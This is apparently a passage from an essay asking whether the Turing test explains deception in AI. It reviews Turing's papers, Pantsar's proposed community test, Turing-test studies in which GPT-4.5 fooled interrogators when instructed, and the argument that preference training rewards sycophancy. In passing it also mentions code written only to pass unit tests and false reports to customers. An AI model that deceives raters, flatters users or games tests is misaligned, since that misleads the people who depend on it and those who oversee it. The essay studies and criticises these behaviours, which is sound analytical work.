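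Turing seems to have been uneasy about building machines specifically to pass his test. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) quotes a 1951 lecture in which Turing discussed educating a machine by choosing its experiences. He said that arranging them so that the machine developed a structure its designers had already planned would be "a gross form of cheating". In his 1950 paper, he also expected a machine that would learn to make human mistakes naturally, without special coaching. Gonçalves concludes that a machine qualifies only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass, and that deception was just a playful means to an end.

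That conclusion is too strong, because Turing's reply about the sums refers to a machine "programmed for playing the game". Turing seems to have noticed the tension, since he asks readers to reconcile his remark about coaching with an earlier passage, apparently the one on deliberate mistakes. It is easier to defend Pantsar's view that Turing probably did not regard deception as a primary characteristic of intelligence, even though it remained central to his test.

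The Turing test does not define intelligence as deception, because Turing treats passing as enough to show thinking but not as necessary for it. He accepts that a machine might think very differently from a person and therefore do badly in the game. He calls this objection "very strong" and answers only that it need not trouble us if a machine does well.

The game requires a machine to lie about what it is, but gives it no general reason to invent facts, which is the kind of falsehood that troubles chatbot users. When the interrogator in Turing's sample dialogue asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the respondent declines, as a person might: "Count me out on this one. I never could write poetry." A machine that confidently supplied a birthday for every obscure person would soon reveal that it wasn't human, whereas accuracy scoring would reward it for guessing. The game's incentives are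 therefore a poor explanation for hallucinations about obscure facts.

Sycophancy fits somewhat better, because it also depends on the judge's reaction. But an interrogator trying to expose a machine wants something quite different from a customer hoping for praise.

### A test without impersonation

Pantsar's remedy keeps a test of behaviour but stops asking machines to perform for an examiner. In the first stage of the proposed *community-based intelligence test*, an AI system joins an online community and takes part in its ordinary work, without anyone telling the members that it is a machine. In a community of mathematicians, for example, the system might write papers and discuss them for a couple of years. The organisers then find out whether the members recognised it as a machine.

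Pantsar separates two kinds of deception here. The organisers would still hide the system's identity, perhaps with a human-sounding name and an email address, but its developers would not design its output to fool anyone. The system would have the same aim as the other members, in this example to do good mathematics, and it could outperform them.

This removes the reason to make deliberate arithmetic mistakes, but it doesn't remove the reward for concealment. Pantsar says the system would admit to being a computer if a member asked, but the question alone would show suspicion and count as a failure, so a developer who wanted to pass would still benefit from making the system seem human. Pantsar concedes that developers could abuse the test this way, and hopes the embarrassment of admitting it would discourage them. That is a weak safeguard if a pass is commercially valuable. The members would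 also be taking part in an experiment without knowing it, and Pantsar says researchers would have to settle such ethical questions before running the test.

A simpler way to remove the incentive to deceive would be to tell the community which member is the machine and ask how good its work is. Turing hid the machine to protect it from prejudice, and this change would give up that protection. In mathematics, though, other members can check a proof regardless of who wrote it.

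### Whether AI researchers adopted the test

Turing's paper influenced how researchers described their goal. According to Gonçalves, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two pioneers of AI, took from it the problem of making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. Although this definition refers to human opinion, a program can meet it by playing chess or proving theorems, without pretending to be anyone. Gonçalves says that neither man considered running the test.

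Attempts to run the Turing test attracted little respect. From 1991 the businessman Hugh Loebner funded an annual contest for chatbots, and in 1995 Minsky urged him to "revoke his stupid prize". Gonçalves blames the contest's style on Joseph Weizenbaum, who had presented his 1960s chatbot ELIZA, which used scripted psychotherapy prompts, as a form of Turing's test. Weizenbaum used ELIZA to explore how easily people attribute intelligence to a simple program, whereas Turing had wanted to know whether a machine could learn enough to converse.

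Reported passes of the Turing test also changed little. Pantsar recalls that in 2000 the Turing scholar Jack Copeland thought a program might soon fool three judges in ten, and expected people to hail a pass as a crowning achievement of technology. The chatbot Eugene Goostman reached that level in 2014, but researchers' response was lukewarm. If fooling a judge had been the field's working definition of intelligence, they should have treated this as a breakthrough, or at least explained why it did not count.

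The test may have had more influence outside the field. Communications of the ACM's *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test* reports on an October 2025 meeting at the Royal Society in London, where speakers agreed that the test had become a distraction because people are so easy to fool. Cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of the speakers, said that society is betting heavily on human-level AI being close, partly because language models arguably pass the test. That would give companies a commercial reason to build machines that seem human, but it would not show that researchers choose their benchmarks on that basis.

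### Whether present-day scoring repeats the game

Most benchmarks do not measure whether an answer seems human. Nine of the ten that Kalai's group surveyed mark answers right or wrong. A model that passes a benchmark by solving an olympiad problem has not deceived anyone, although Porcino treats "passing" a benchmark and "passing" as a person as the same kind of success. Accuracy scoring encourages false answers, but a wrong guess does not fool the grader.

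Preference training looks more like the game, since a person's judgment determines what is rewarded. But Turing's interrogator knows that one player is lying and tries to identify the liar, while a rater compares two responses and picks the more useful or pleasing one. Porcino asserts that preference training descends from Turing's game but names nobody who designed it with the game in mind, and without historical evidence the connection is an analogy. Developers also had a practical reason to use human raters, because many requests have no reference answer.

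The last section of Turing's paper, on machines that learn, contains a closer parallel. Turing describes a machine in which events that lead to a reward signal become more likely to recur, and events that lead to a punishment signal become less likely to. He had tried this, with limited success. He adds that the teacher will often be largely ignorant of what happens inside the machine, and that learning is a search for behaviour that will satisfy "the teacher (or some other criterion)".

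This fairly describes reinforcement learning from human ratings, but it has nothing to do with impersonation. A machine can satisfy a teacher by giving correct answers, if the teacher can tell that they are correct.

### What happened when GPT-4.5 passed

For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran 1,023 games in which an interrogator chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then decided which was the person. The interrogators and human witnesses were drawn from 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants.

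Jones and Bergen gave two language models two sets of instructions. Both told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and one also gave it the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human.

| Model | With persona | Without persona |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% |

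A rate of 50% would mean that interrogators could not tell the machine from the person. GPT-4.5 with its persona scored above that, so interrogators judged it to be the human more often than they did the real people it was playing against. ELIZA scored 23%, and GPT-4o without a persona scored 21%.

Longer conversations did not reverse the result. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment with 205 new participants and 15-minute games, in which interrogators chose GPT-5 with a persona as the human 59% of the time.

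Whether these results count as a pass depends on the rules. Even without a persona, GPT-4.5 exceeded the 30% of wrong identifications in Turing's forecast. But Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, argue that Turing never meant the forecast as the pass mark, and that the mark should come from games between a man and a woman. They ran 37 of those games and 37 with a machine, the older GPT-4-Turbo, all without a time limit. All but one interrogator identified the machine. They had instructed the model to use formal language, whereas Jones and Bergen's persona was casual. Because the model, the time limit and the style all differed, the two studies don't show which of these mattered most.

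The persona's effect is more useful for judging Porcino's argument, because the goal of deceiving the interrogator was the same with and without it. GPT-4.5 had already gone through post-training, so if that training were the imitation game in another form, the model should have played well as soon as it was told the goal. Instead, it lost to the real person in 64% of games without a persona, and did better only when researchers described a character for it to play. Bergen, quoted in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, suggests that the models can appear human but are less able to work out how to do so.

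Dolan reports that interrogators tended to take spelling mistakes, gaps in knowledge and an informal manner as signs of a person. Developers, however, generally train assistants to be knowledgeable and to write correctly. So although post-training may well reward models for making a good impression, it evidently does not reward them for seeming human.

The experiment shows that models can deceive people very effectively when told to. Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models" and concludes that they seem to be good at it. Because they were following instructions, their success is not evidence that they would mislead anyone without being asked.

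### Deception in the design of machines

Imitation also influenced modern products through design. In *Artificial intelligence and gullible humans*, Simone Natale argues that deception is as central to AI as circuits and software. AI researchers studied how people react to machines that appear intelligent, then used what they learned to design new ones. Natale also treats deception as an ordinary part of perception and social life. For example, the same pattern recognition that leads someone to mistake a bush for a deer can also alert them to real danger.

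Natale cites as an example the Twitter account of NASA's Perseverance rover, which described Mars in the first person although NASA's press office wrote the posts. Some people asked whether this was deceptive. Most followers presumably knew that the rover did not write them, so the account may have created an appealing illusion without giving them a false belief.

Deception in Natale's sense is therefore much broader than systematically producing false beliefs in pursuit of some goal. It covers both a chatbot that says "I" and one that invents a clinical trial, so it can't explain why a model would invent a trial. If deception is part of all perception and communication, finding it in AI doesn't show that the field's idea of intelligence is flawed.

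Natale's point about designers is more helpful because it describes an observable process. A company learns which behaviour users respond to and builds more of it into the product. OpenAI did this when it used thumbs-up ratings in the GPT-4o update that it withdrew, and nobody at the company needed to believe that fooling people is a form of intelligence.

### The claim that survives

The Turing test does not provide a general explanation for deception in AI systems. It does reward deception, but Turing did not use it to define intelligence, researchers largely ignored the machines that passed, and most benchmarks check whether answers are correct. Regardless of this history, training a model on the verdicts of judges who can go only by impressions can teach it to deceive them if false answers impress them more than honest ones.

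This claim covers flattery and persuasive errors. It does not cover the false birthdays that base models produce, because pretraining involves no judge, or the guesses that accuracy scoring encourages, because the grader has the answer. It also does not cover code written to satisfy a unit test, though it may cover a false report to the customer afterwards.

Turing's test also allows for better judges. Turing compares a version of his game without the human rival to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks a student who has written a sonnet why it compares someone to a summer's day and whether a spring day would do as well. The student replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests a winter's day, which would scan, and the student has to find another reason. A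 rater who sees two models' finished answers for a minute or two can't question either model like this. Follow-up questions, or time to consult the sources, would make raters less likely to prefer an answer because it sounds right.
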